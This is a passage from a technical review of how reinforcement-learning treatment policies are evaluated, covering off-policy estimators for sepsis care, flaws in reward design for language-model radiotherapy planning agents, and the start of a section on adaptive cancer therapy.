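This works because the average of wG over the doctors' records is the sum of P_b × (P_e / P_b) × G over all possible records. P_b cancels, leaving the average return under the new policy. The calculation needs no patient simulator, but it needs the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment, which researchers have to estimate from the same records. Doctors must also have sometimes chosen each treatment the new policy might choose.

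Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted importance sampling estimate always falls within the range of returns in the records. It is biased when records are few, but the bias shrinks as their number grows. A per-decision version (WPDIS), which Wu and colleagues reported, weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later treatment cannot change an earlier reward. This helps little when most of the reward comes at the end.

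### When one patient decides the result

Suppose four patients each go through three treatment decisions. At every decision, doctors give a drug 20% of the time, while the new policy would give it 80% of the time. Each decision to give the drug multiplies a patient's weight by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each decision not to give it multiplies the weight by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discount.

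| Patient | Treatment received | Weight | Share of total weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug, drug, drug | 64 | 93.8% | Survived |
| B | Drug, drug, none | 4 | 5.9% | Died |
| C | Drug, none, none | 0.25 | 0.4% | Survived |
| D | None, none, none | 0.016 | 0.02% | Died |

Half the patients survived, so the doctors' average return is zero. Plain importance sampling estimates the new policy's value at 1,506, although no patient's return can exceed 100. Weighted importance sampling estimates it at 88, which makes the policy look excellent. If patient A had died instead, the weighted estimate would have been −99.

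The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would carry about as much information:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four equal weights would give 4. The weights in the table give 1.13, so the estimate rests on little more than one patient.

Longer treatment makes this worse. Records in the AI Clinician's data average about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 16,384 would receive the recommended treatment at all 14 steps. Real agreement tends to persist from step to step, so more patients would match, but if a policy always gives its recommended treatment, any patient whose doctor deviated even once still gets zero weight. Komorowski and colleagues avoided these zero weights by scoring a softened version of their policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time.

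Even a large database can yield a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used data from 44,894 patients to evaluate a learned policy for preventing blood clots after stroke. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors, and it scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign of a flaw in the patient model or the evaluation. They argued that importance sampling leaves out difficult cases in which the policy disagrees with the doctors, while the doctors' score includes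 every death.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the method keeps only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician could not benefit in this way because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them (30% of the time versus 17%).

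The explanation is convincing, but accepting it means accepting the critics' main point, that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care because of which patients it counts. Heavier use of vasopressors rules out a bias towards untreated patients, but not one towards, say, patients who needed a vasopressor briefly and then recovered. Choosing among 500 policies by their weighted scores also favours a policy whose few matching patients happened to survive, which is why the test on a separate database mattered.

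Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Their policy advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. The patient's doctors had also accepted a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests the circumstances were unusual.

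Some of the reply's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The patient model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' treatment, against a true rate of 22.5%, which shows only that the model reproduces past care. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment, so in the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. At 5%, each matching step multiplies a patient's weight by about 20, so two multiply it by about 400.

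Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

### Adding a model's prediction

The doubly robust estimator tries to reduce the dependence on a few heavy weights by starting from a model's prediction. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted return if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the new policy takes over afterwards, and let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂ over the treatments the new policy might choose. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the formula as

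V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γV_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where ρₜ is the weight for a single step. The part in brackets is the gap between what happened and what the model predicted.

This example has one decision about the drug and uses the same probabilities as before. The model predicts a return of 50 with the drug and 0 without it, so V̂ is 0.8 × 50 = 40. If the drug's true value is only 20, the correct estimate is 0.8 × 20 = 16. The correction then averages 4 × (20 − 50) = −120 among patients who received the drug. They make up a fifth of the records, so the overall correction is −24, and the estimate falls from 40 to 16.

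The estimator is called doubly robust because either the weights or the model can be wrong, as long as the other is correct. Correct weights remove the model's error, as in this example. If the model is correct, the gaps average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. But the individual corrections are still large. A survivor who received the drug contributes 240, and a patient who died after receiving it contributes −560, so a small sample gives a very noisy estimate. Researchers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but makes the estimate depend more on the model. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested two doubly robust estimators and two forms of per-decision importance sampling on sepsis records, and judged all four unreliable for evaluating policies from those records.

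None of these formulas corrects for information that doctors used but did not record. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a blood pressure of 60 mmHg, doctors gave vasopressors mostly to those who were visibly getting worse. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, importance sampling would average the outcomes of the 50 treated patients and predict a pressure of 62, but treating all 100 would produce 68. The estimate is wrong even though the effective sample size of 50 is adequate. A model fitted to the same records would also predict 62, so combining it with importance sampling would not help.

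### An experiment with a known answer

Researchers cannot tell from hospital records how wrong an estimate of a new policy's results is, because nobody knows how the patients would have done under that policy. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used a small sepsis simulator, where they could run the policy and compare its results with the estimate.

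The simulated patients have four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

The simulated doctors knew everything about the patient and treated almost optimally, choosing at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of the doctors' patients, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They fitted a patient model to the remaining data by counting transitions, then found the best policy in that model.

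The new policy scored higher than the doctors under both weighted importance sampling and simulation in the learned model. But when Oberst and Sontag ran it on 1,000 new patients in the original simulator, it did worse than the doctors.

They then looked for the reason by replaying individual cases. For each recorded patient, the method works out which chance events could have produced the observed course, holds those events fixed and changes only the treatment. This requires an assumption that no data can test, since different models of chance can fit the same records yet predict different outcomes for the same patient under the new treatment. They assume that an outcome changes only if the new treatment makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one.

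Averaged over all patients, the replays were as overoptimistic as the other estimates. But they identified the 10% of patients who had died and whom the model predicted the new policy would have saved. In one of these cases, the full chart showed dangerously low glucose at several points where the policy would have stopped treatment. The learned model had no glucose data. It had learned that patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops, which was true only because the doctors had also been checking glucose.

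The experiment shows that two different methods can agree and both be wrong because they lack the same variable. It does not show how often real estimates mislead, because Oberst and Sontag designed it so that the policy would fail.

### Planning and grading with related models

In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) rely partly on such agreement. At each decision, their system uses a learned patient model to simulate the next 24 hours under several treatments, picks the treatment with the best predicted result, and plans again when new data arrive. It uses this method, called model predictive control, instead of a trained policy. A doctor can change the goal, for instance from preventing death to reducing organ failure, without retraining the patient model.

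The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 75 million parameters. It represents a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as a lactate result or a dose of hydrocortisone, and predicts the next event. To simulate a treatment, the program inserts the drug into the sequence. Pickard and colleagues trained the model on 2022–2026 records from 36,930 intensive-care patients at two academic and six community hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. About 11% were diagnosed with sepsis, and the evaluation covers only these patients. The planner chooses among vasopressors, antibiotics, steroids and none of these.

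Both the planner and a conventional learned policy scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, with no clear difference between the two. Pickard and colleagues do not report an effective sample size. They also scored a softened version of the planner, which can behave very differently from the real one. If the four options had predicted mortalities of 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%, and the softening formula used those probabilities directly, the softened version would choose the best option only 29% of the time, while the real planner would always choose it.

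In simulation, the planner clearly beat the conventional policy on both organ failure and mortality. The test setup partly guarantees this, because the planner searches for treatments that lead to good outcomes in the patient model, and the same model is then used to score them.

Pickard and colleagues tested for this problem. They let the planner use a copy of the model saved 40% of the way through training, while a later, more accurate copy simulated and scored the patients. The planner's results got only a little worse, more for mortality than for organ failure, but it still outperformed the doctors. The researchers conclude that the planner is not merely exploiting a model it shares with the evaluation.

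The test does rule out exploitation of random errors that further training removed from the early copy, because a planner that depended on those errors would have lost its advantage. But both copies come from the same training run, with the same patients and variables. If doctors' treatment habits make vasopressors look harmful in the records, the later copy will learn that pattern more thoroughly. The planner would then avoid vasopressors, and the evaluator would score that choice favorably.

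Their own test of the model's response to drugs suggests this risk is real. They added 1 to 20 doses of a drug to the records of severely ill patients and had the model predict mortality.

| Doses inserted | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 38% | 41% | 37% | 12% |
| Vasopressors | 49% | 58% | 73% | 52% |
| Antibiotics | 44% | 44% | 41% | 50% |

Ten doses of vasopressor raise predicted mortality from 49% to 73%, as one would expect if the model associates the drug with severe illness. Pickard and colleagues describe a consistent decrease with steroids, but nearly all of it appears after ten doses, which few patients can have received in a day. They acknowledge that confounding may make the simulations unreliable.

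The evaluator would be more independent if it were built from different data than the planner. With records from eight hospitals, researchers could fit the planner's model to some hospitals and the evaluator's to the others. This would expose habits peculiar to one hospital, but not those that doctors everywhere share.

### Steroids point both ways

Doctors have argued for decades about whether to give corticosteroids in sepsis. These drugs suppress harmful inflammation but also weaken the body's defence against infection. Researchers have run more than 60 randomized trials. Pickard and colleagues quote a 2025 Cochrane review of the evidence as finding that steroids "probably reduce 28-day and hospital mortality". They also quote a 2023 reinforcement learning study by Bologheanu and colleagues, which suggested that the best policy might use steroids less than doctors do.

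The policy that Zhang, Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, shows the same tendency. They trained it on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 372 from a multi-hospital database. On the first day, it would have given steroids to 55% of the MIMIC-IV patients, compared with the 63% who received them. In the other database, it would have given them to 22%, compared with the 47% who received them.

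The paper evaluates its policy with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on the records to predict the new policy's return. In MIMIC-IV, the policy scored 1.94 and the doctors scored 1.84. The doctors' score can't be right on the scale the paper describes. Survival earns 1 point and death costs 1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average from survival and death alone is 0.23. The paper adds small bonuses for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, but even the largest possible bonuses on all seven days would raise that average only to about 1.3. The error in the doctors' score is therefore much larger than the 0.10 difference between the two scores, which gives little reason to trust that difference.

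Zhang and colleagues also excluded every patient who never received steroids. Their data on days without steroids therefore come only from patients who received them on other days, so the data are a poor guide to who should get steroids at all.

The trials are much better evidence than records on the average effect, because they assigned the drug at random. They do not show the best dose or starting day for an individual, since each trial compares a few fixed protocols. A drug that helps on average can also harm some patients, so a policy that gave less steroid overall could in principle be right. Researchers can use records to predict which patients the drug might harm, and could then test the prediction in a new trial.

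When set to reduce mortality, EHR-MPC recommends more steroids than doctors gave. Pickard and colleagues count this as clinical support because it agrees with the trials. But a policy can use a drug either more or less than doctors do, so a match in direction is weak confirmation. Comparing the size of the effect would be more informative. A fall in predicted mortality from 38% to 12% is far too large to infer from a review that finds a probable benefit.

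### Doctors who adapt the advice

Off-policy estimates assume that the patient gets the treatment the policy recommends. In a hospital, a doctor would see the recommendation first. Earlier experiments measured how far doctors followed such advice. One of them, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios and the AI Clinician's suggested doses. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) write in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that such studies did not consider whether the advice was good.

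Sivaraman and colleagues studied a different policy, which finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 held-out patients, weighted importance sampling estimated that it scored 2.97 points above the doctors, a statistically significant difference. But among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below them. That deficit was not statistically significant, but the drop compared with other patients was. There was no such drop among patients who were simply very ill, as measured by high organ-failure scores.

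They then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the adviser, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Following the recommendation every time would have scored only 31.8%, and the physicians clearly did better than that.

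They often did this by choosing a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the fluid advice and changing the vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported the same pattern. One participant reported thinking about the patient for longer because it felt as if someone were watching. Advice that listed treatments to avoid worked less well, and 42.9% of the choices made with it were top-rated. A policy's estimated value can therefore be higher or lower than its value to a doctor, though this evidence comes from written cases, with experts' ratings standing in for survival.

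### Checks on an estimate

The easiest check is to score policies whose quality is already known. The method should reproduce the doctors' actual results, and it should not rank withholding all treatment from patients in shock above treating them. Researchers can then convert the new policy's score into a death rate and ask whether any change in dosing could plausibly achieve it.

Every weighted estimate should come with an effective sample size, both overall and for each important group of patients. A good average can hide a group for whom the advice is worse, as Sivaraman and colleagues' result shows. If the conclusion changes when the weights are capped at a different level, the records do not support it.

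Comparing estimators can expose an error, but agreement between them cannot rule one out. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate of the policy's improvement differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, above the limit of 0.02 set in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007.

Clinicians can also review the patients whom the policy would supposedly have saved, as Oberst and Sontag propose. They should have the full chart, including notes and test results that the model never received, because the model's output will not reveal a variable that was missing from its data.

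If the evaluation uses a patient model, researchers can also compare the model's predicted treatment effects with the results of completed trials, as HealthFormer's developers did. They should finalize the simulation before looking at a trial's results and include any prespecified subgroups, since a model can match the average effect and still be wrong about which patients benefit.

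## Radiotherapy planning with a dose calculator as the source of reward

A radiotherapy plan is a set of instructions for a linear accelerator, a machine that aims high-energy X-rays at a tumour. It specifies the angle of each beam, the amount of radiation it delivers, and the movements of the thin metal leaves that shape it. A program can calculate the resulting dose from well-tested physics, so the calculation avoids the confounding that distorts sepsis models. The score is more often the weak point, because someone has to decide how much each dose matters.

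### From beams to dose

The calculation starts with a CT scan, which shows the density of the patient's tissues. A doctor or a program outlines the tumour and nearby organs. The planning software then divides the body into small blocks called voxels and each beam into narrow beamlets, and calculates how much energy each beamlet deposits in each voxel. One method, Monte Carlo simulation, follows a large number of particles along random paths through the tissue. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy), or one joule of energy per kilogram.

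Doses from separate beamlets add together. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, a benchmark for head-and-neck cancer, can therefore write the whole calculation as

d = Ax

where x lists the intensities of the beamlets, A holds the dose that one unit of each beamlet gives to each voxel, and d is the dose in every voxel.

Suppose a patient can be treated with two beamlets. One unit from the front gives the tumour 2 Gy and the bowel 1 Gy. One unit from the side gives the tumour 1.5 Gy, the bowel 0.3 Gy and the hip 0.9 Gy. To give the tumour 60 Gy, a planner could use 30 units from the front, which gives the bowel 30 Gy and the hip none, or 40 units from the side, which gives the bowel 12 Gy and the hip 36 Gy. Combining 15 units from the front with 20 from the side gives the bowel 21 Gy and the hip 18 Gy. The physics is the same for all three plans, and the choice between them depends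 on how much a gray to the bowel matters compared with a gray to the hip.

A real plan has hundreds or thousands of beamlets, too many to set by hand. Instead, a human planner gives each goal a weight, such as a high one for covering the tumour and a lower one for sparing the bladder, and an optimizer finds the beamlet intensities that best satisfy the weighted goals. These objective weights are unrelated to the weights inside a neural network. The planner looks at the result, changes the weights and runs the optimizer again. Jafar and Jia write that this takes hours, and can take days if the doctor requests revisions. An AI planner takes over this repeated adjustment. Its action is usually a new set of objective weights, its simulator is the optimizer together with the dose calculator, and its reward is a score for the finished plan.

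The calculated dose can still be wrong for a particular patient. A full bladder moves the prostate, tumours shrink during treatment, and a badly drawn outline assigns the dose to the wrong organ. Different calculation methods also give slightly different results. *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (2026) compares automatic prostate plans with plans from Eclipse, a commercial planning system, under four different dose calculators. This is a useful check because a planner that had exploited a quirk of one calculator would probably lose its advantage under the others.

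### From dose to a score

Doctors usually summarize the dose to an organ with a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows what share of the organ receives at least a given dose. A clinical goal often sets a requirement for a single point on this curve. For instance, D99 ≥ 66.5 Gy means at least 99% of the target must receive 66.5 Gy or more. For organs that stop working if any small part fails, such as the spinal cord, the goal limits the dose to the 0.1 cubic centimetres that receive the most radiation. For the parotid glands, which make saliva, it limits the average dose.

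Miao and colleagues use ten such goals, three for tumour coverage and seven for healthy organs. The score is the average number of grays by which a plan misses them:

score = (1/10) × Σ max(0, amount by which the plan misses the goal)

Zero is best. All ten goals count equally, so two plans can have the same score and very different risks.

| Measurement | Limit (Gy) | Plan A (Gy) | Plan B (Gy) |
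|---|---|---|---|
| Right parotid gland, average dose | 26 | 36 | 26 |
| Spinal cord, hottest 0.1 cc | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Other eight goals | – | All met | All met |
| Score | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Plan A makes a permanently dry mouth more likely. Few doctors would accept Plan B, which increases the risk of spinal cord damage that can paralyse the patient. A designer could weight cord violations 10 or 20 times as heavily, but that number would be a judgement about harm, like the weights in the insulin scores.

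The score also does not improve when a plan does better than a limit requires. A spinal cord dose of 44 Gy scores the same as one of 30 Gy, although the lower dose leaves more room for error if the patient lies a few millimetres out of place.

Experts don't plan to these limits. The reference plans in the benchmark met all ten goals for only 15% of patients, and met 73.7% of the individual goals. The best language-model planner met 82.0% of the individual goals. The experts may have accepted missing the larynx goal to protect something the score doesn't measure, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the model plans better than they do.

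### Beam angles from a general-purpose model

In *Transforming Multimodal Models into Action Models for Radiotherapy* (February 2025), Ferrante, Carosi and colleagues connected GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to the open-source planning program matRad. The model received slices of a CT scan and chose up to five beam angles. matRad then simulated the dose and returned a score, which was added to the model's prompt for its next attempt. The researchers call this few-shot reinforcement learning, but they did not train GPT-4V's weights. For comparison, they trained a conventional network for 3,000 episodes, which took about a week on one graphics card.

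GPT-4V's plans had an average reward of −212, compared with −259 for the trained network and −294 for random angles. The paper reports 100 plans per method, but its statistical tests correspond to 30. All plans used the prostate data supplied with matRad, and the paper does not state how many patients the data cover.

The reward itself has a serious flaw. With the paper's settings, it is

R = Σ e^−(100 − D)² − Σ max(0, D − L)

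The first sum runs over the voxels of the target, which should receive 100 Gy, and the second over the voxels of healthy organs, where L is the dose limit. A target voxel that receives exactly 100 Gy scores 1 point. One that is 1 Gy off scores 0.37, and one that is 3 Gy off scores almost nothing, the same as a voxel that receives no radiation. Leaving the beam off would therefore score zero, which is better than the average plan from any of the three methods. GPT-4V had little opportunity to exploit this because it controlled only the number and angles of the beams, but a policy that also set their intensity might soon have learned to leave the cancer untreated.

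In a follow-up, *Beam angle optimization for radiotherapy using LLMs via reinforcement-learning inspired iterative refinement*, some of the same researchers (Cammarota, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to choose beam angles, again without training it. Its angles beat random ones in every configuration for liver and head-and-neck cancer, and in most configurations for prostate cancer. The study compared them only with random angles, which are a weak baseline.

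### DOLA inside a commercial planning system

The Dose Optimization Language Agent (DOLA), from March 2025, works in Eclipse, dose calculation software of the kind hospitals use for real patients. The agent runs Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, on the hospital's own computers, so patient data stays in the hospital. *Autonomous Radiotherapy Treatment Planning Using DOLA* (2025) tested it on 18 past prostate patients, each prescribed 60 Gy over 20 sessions, with ten attempts per plan.

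The version with 70 billion parameters achieved final scores about 16% higher than the version with 8 billion. Letting the agent look up earlier attempts improved the score by 19.8%. Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2025) report this gain as 11.8% in a conference abstract, *Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning*, and explain that the agent could retrieve three previous attempts for the same patient.

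Both accounts say that reinforcement learning made the agent reach good plans sooner, but neither describes training Llama's weights. The reward appears to have guided the agent's choices while it planned. It favoured covering the target and sparing organs, according to the rules of a prostate cancer trial called PROFIT. The final score was highest with retrieval alone. The reported gains are differences between versions of DOLA, so they do not show how its plans compare with those the 18 patients received.

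### Passing a trained planner's settings to a language model

Some planners learn from the dose calculator by updating the weights of a neural network. *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy* (2025) describes one for a treatment in which doctors insert a radioactive source through needles in the prostate. The planner moves one needle at a time and sets how long the source stays at each point. After training on one patient, it produced plans for ten others that covered the prostate about as well as the clinic's own plans, with smaller hot spots and a lower dose to the urethra.

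*Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) also describes a planner trained on a single patient, this time for external-beam radiotherapy. The planner then produced plans with the maximum score for many other patients. Kwon and colleagues' single-patient insulin policies did worse on new patients. An important difference is that a radiotherapy planner, unlike an insulin controller, can run the dose calculator on the new patient and correct a poor plan before treatment.

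In *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, the same group (Abrar, Jia and Chi, 2026) passed on what this planner had learned by putting the final settings from 20 of its successful prostate plans in GPT-4o's prompt, without changing the model's weights. GPT-4o then adjusted the settings for new cases, for up to 20 rounds, in a planning system the researchers had built. A plan earns one point for each clinical goal it meets. The optimizer has to give 95% of the target the prescribed dose, so a plan cannot gain points by undertreating the tumour.

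| Test (ten runs each) | Full marks | Score at start | Without the 20 plans | With the 20 plans | Rounds without | Rounds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, 7 beams | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| Prostate, 180 beams, hips added | 15 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Liver, 7 beams | 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |

When its prompt included the settings, GPT-4o got full marks in all 30 runs. Without them, it tended to raise every objective weight at once, in one case to around 10¹⁵. This achieves little because the balance between organs depends on the weights' relative sizes.

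The comparison does not show how much the language model contributed. It needed only about two rounds on the first test, which suggests that the 20 plans nearly gave it the answer. A program that used the median of each setting might have scored nearly as well, but Abrar and colleagues did not try one. They consider the liver result a demanding test of whether the settings transfer to another part of the body, but all ten liver runs used the same patient with different starting points.

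### Newer models and a faster, rougher score

Current language models need less help. In Miao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted 12 objective weights without training or example plans. The tests covered 60 patients, each with ten target dose maps. Running the optimizer takes several minutes, so each method could run it only three times per case. Between runs, the method could use a learned model to predict the score.

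Compared with leaving every weight at 1, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the average violation by 0.61 Gy. The best conventional search method with the same limits reduced it by 0.23 Gy. That method achieved a 0.65 Gy reduction when it could run the optimizer 16 times, but it then took about two hours per case instead of 27 minutes. So the language model's main advantage is needing fewer tries. Its plans still had large individual violations, with the worst in each plan averaging 6.65 Gy, down from 10 Gy.

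The learned estimate reintroduces simulator error. Its average error was 0.22 Gy on settings chosen in advance to cover the range evenly, but 0.36 Gy on the settings that the agent sent to the optimizer. Some of the increase may come from the two tests using different patients, but error should also rise when a planner searches for settings that an imperfect model scores highly. Miao and colleagues limit the effect of these errors by choosing the final plan only from those that the optimizer has computed, so a bad estimate can waste one of the three runs but can't cause a worse plan to be chosen over a better one.

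### Blinded review and deliverability

A doctor may reject a plan that scores well, so researchers also ask doctors to judge the plans, preferably without telling them who or what made each one. In *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026), the researchers drew 30 patients at random and showed reviewers one plan for each, either the plan the patient had received or an automatic one. Reviewers never saw both plans for the same patient, so they could not guess the source by comparing them. Three senior oncologists and a physicist from three countries each rated 20 plans as acceptable, acceptable after minor editing or unacceptable. A separate program recalculated the doses.

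Review matters even more when software also draws the organ outlines. Changing the outline of the rectum changes the dose-volume figures even if the beam stays the same, so the figures alone are not enough to judge which plan is better. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, the reviewers were oncologists who had not drawn the targets for the manual plans.

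*Practical Radiation Oncology* published a lung cancer study of this kind on 16 September 2026. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, three doctors who did not know the source of each plan judged 87.9% of the automatic plans for 33 patients acceptable without change. Planning took about eight minutes instead of two to three hours. The system used scans of lung function to steer radiation away from the parts of the lungs that work best, and reduced the average dose to those parts by 15.1% compared with conventional manual planning.

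The result is probably not evidence about learned rewards. *Automatic lung dose painting for functional lung avoidance radiotherapy* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar planner, also evaluated on 33 prospectively collected cases, and may be an earlier report on the same system. Its network learned to predict the dose maps of existing plans, and an optimizer then found beams that came close to the predicted map. The network therefore learned by imitation, without trial and error or a reward to maximize. On the 33 cases, the automatic plans gave functional lung 6.0% less dose than conventional manual plans, but about the same as manual plans that also tried to spare it. The dose reduction came from deciding to protect functional lung, while automation saved the planners' time.

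Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret without the rate for human plans. If the doctors would have rejected one manual plan in eight, an acceptance rate of 87.9% is as good as current practice. Standards also differ between studies. In *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026), only 43% of the fully automatic plans met every clinical goal.

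A plan must also be deliverable, meaning the machine can carry it out accurately. An optimizer may produce a pattern of intensities that the machine's metal leaves can reproduce only roughly, or only with many tiny openings that magnify small errors. Miao and colleagues note that their benchmark omits the conversion into leaf movements, the recalculation of dose and the hospital's quality checks. A designer could add a complexity penalty to the reward, and Jafar and Jia propose scoring delivery time and complexity alongside the clinical goals.

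### From dose to tumour control and complications

A patient wants to be cured without serious side effects, and dose is only a stand-in for both outcomes. Tumour control probability models use the dose to estimate the chance of eliminating the tumour, and normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) models use it to estimate the chance of harming an organ.

A simple tumour control formula is

TCP = 1 / (1 + (D₅₀/D)^4γ)

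where D₅₀ is the dose that controls half of such tumours and γ sets how steeply control rises with dose. With an invented D₅₀ of 65 Gy and a γ of 2, a tumour that receives 70 Gy throughout has a 64% chance of control. At 66.5 Gy the chance is 55%, yet that plan would still pass the goal of D99 ≥ 66.5 Gy with no penalty.

The most common complication model, the Lyman–Kutcher–Burman model, first reduces an uneven dose to a single equivalent one:

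EUD = (Σ vᵢDᵢ^(1/n))ⁿ

Here vᵢ is the share of the organ that receives dose Dᵢ. If n is 1, the result is the average dose, which suits the parotid glands. If n is close to zero, the hottest part dominates, as in the spinal cord. The model then converts the equivalent dose into a probability:

NTCP = Φ((EUD − D₅₀) / (m × D₅₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, D₅₀ is now the dose that injures half of patients, and m sets how gradually risk rises.

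The table shows two invented plans that meet all four limits for the rectum in Abrar and colleagues' score. The risks are calculated assuming n = 0.1, D₅₀ = 77 Gy and m = 0.13, with doses of 62, 67, 73 and 78 Gy in the four bands and 30 Gy elsewhere.

| Share of the rectum receiving | Limit | Plan just inside | Plan well inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60 Gy | 55% | 54% | 30% |
| More than 64.6 Gy | 40% | 39% | 20% |
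| More than 70.8 Gy | 30% | 29% | 10% |
| More than 75 Gy | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| Points earned | – | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Estimated risk of a complication | – | 20% | 7% |

A designer could use these probabilities as the reward, which would put the parotid glands and the spinal cord on a common scale of risk. Someone would still have to decide how many cases of dry mouth are as bad as one case of paralysis. The probabilities come from models fitted to past patients, whose plans all followed similar conventions. A planner that searched for the lowest predicted risk might improve its score by finding an unusual dose pattern whose risk the model predicts poorly.

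The data behind such models are often limited. *Clinical Validation and Prospective Deployment of an Automated Deep Learning-Based Coronary Segmentation* (2025) relates cardiac risk in lung cancer patients to the share of one coronary artery that received at least 15 Gy. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% higher hazard after adjustment for age, earlier heart disease and other factors, but there was no clear relationship before adjustment. The artery is also hard to outline. On scans from another hospital, the overlap between the program's outline and the manual one scored 0.66 for the artery and 0.92 for the whole heart, where 1 is a perfect match.

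Evidence links plan quality to patient outcomes. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of a prostate cancer trial in which 9.1% of patients had plans with an avoidable 10% increase in complication risk, though that risk was a model's estimate. They also cite a link between poor plans and 20% lower two-year survival in head-and-neck cancer. Hospitals that make poor plans may provide worse care in other ways, so better planning alone might not eliminate the whole survival difference. Faster planning could help even if the dose stays the same, since delays before treatment are also associated with worse outcomes.

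None of the reports on these planning agents includes patient outcomes. The lung study's predicted fall in radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, also came from a model. *Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2025) covers a multicentre trial in which patients did receive plans designed to spare functional lung. The trial compared patients' reports of their health with historical standards instead of a randomized control group, so other changes in care could account for any difference. A randomized trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 20% to 15%, and some radiation injuries take years to appear.

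## Choosing cancer drugs with tumour models and past records

Radiotherapy planners can calculate doses from well-tested physics, but cancer drugs have no accepted equivalent because nobody can yet calculate how a tumour will respond to months of treatment. According to *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a 2026 review, reinforcement learning suits treatment that doctors adjust from visit to visit, but its use depends on reliable simulators. So far, researchers have drawn the feedback for reinforcement learning from equations of tumour growth, patient models fitted to records, and oncologists' past decisions.

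### Keeping drug-sensitive cells alive

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate. In advanced cancer this often fails, because some cells already resist the drug, and killing the sensitive cells they compete with gives them room to grow. Adaptive therapy aims to control the tumour rather than eliminate it. It pauses the drug so that some sensitive cells survive and hold the resistant ones back.

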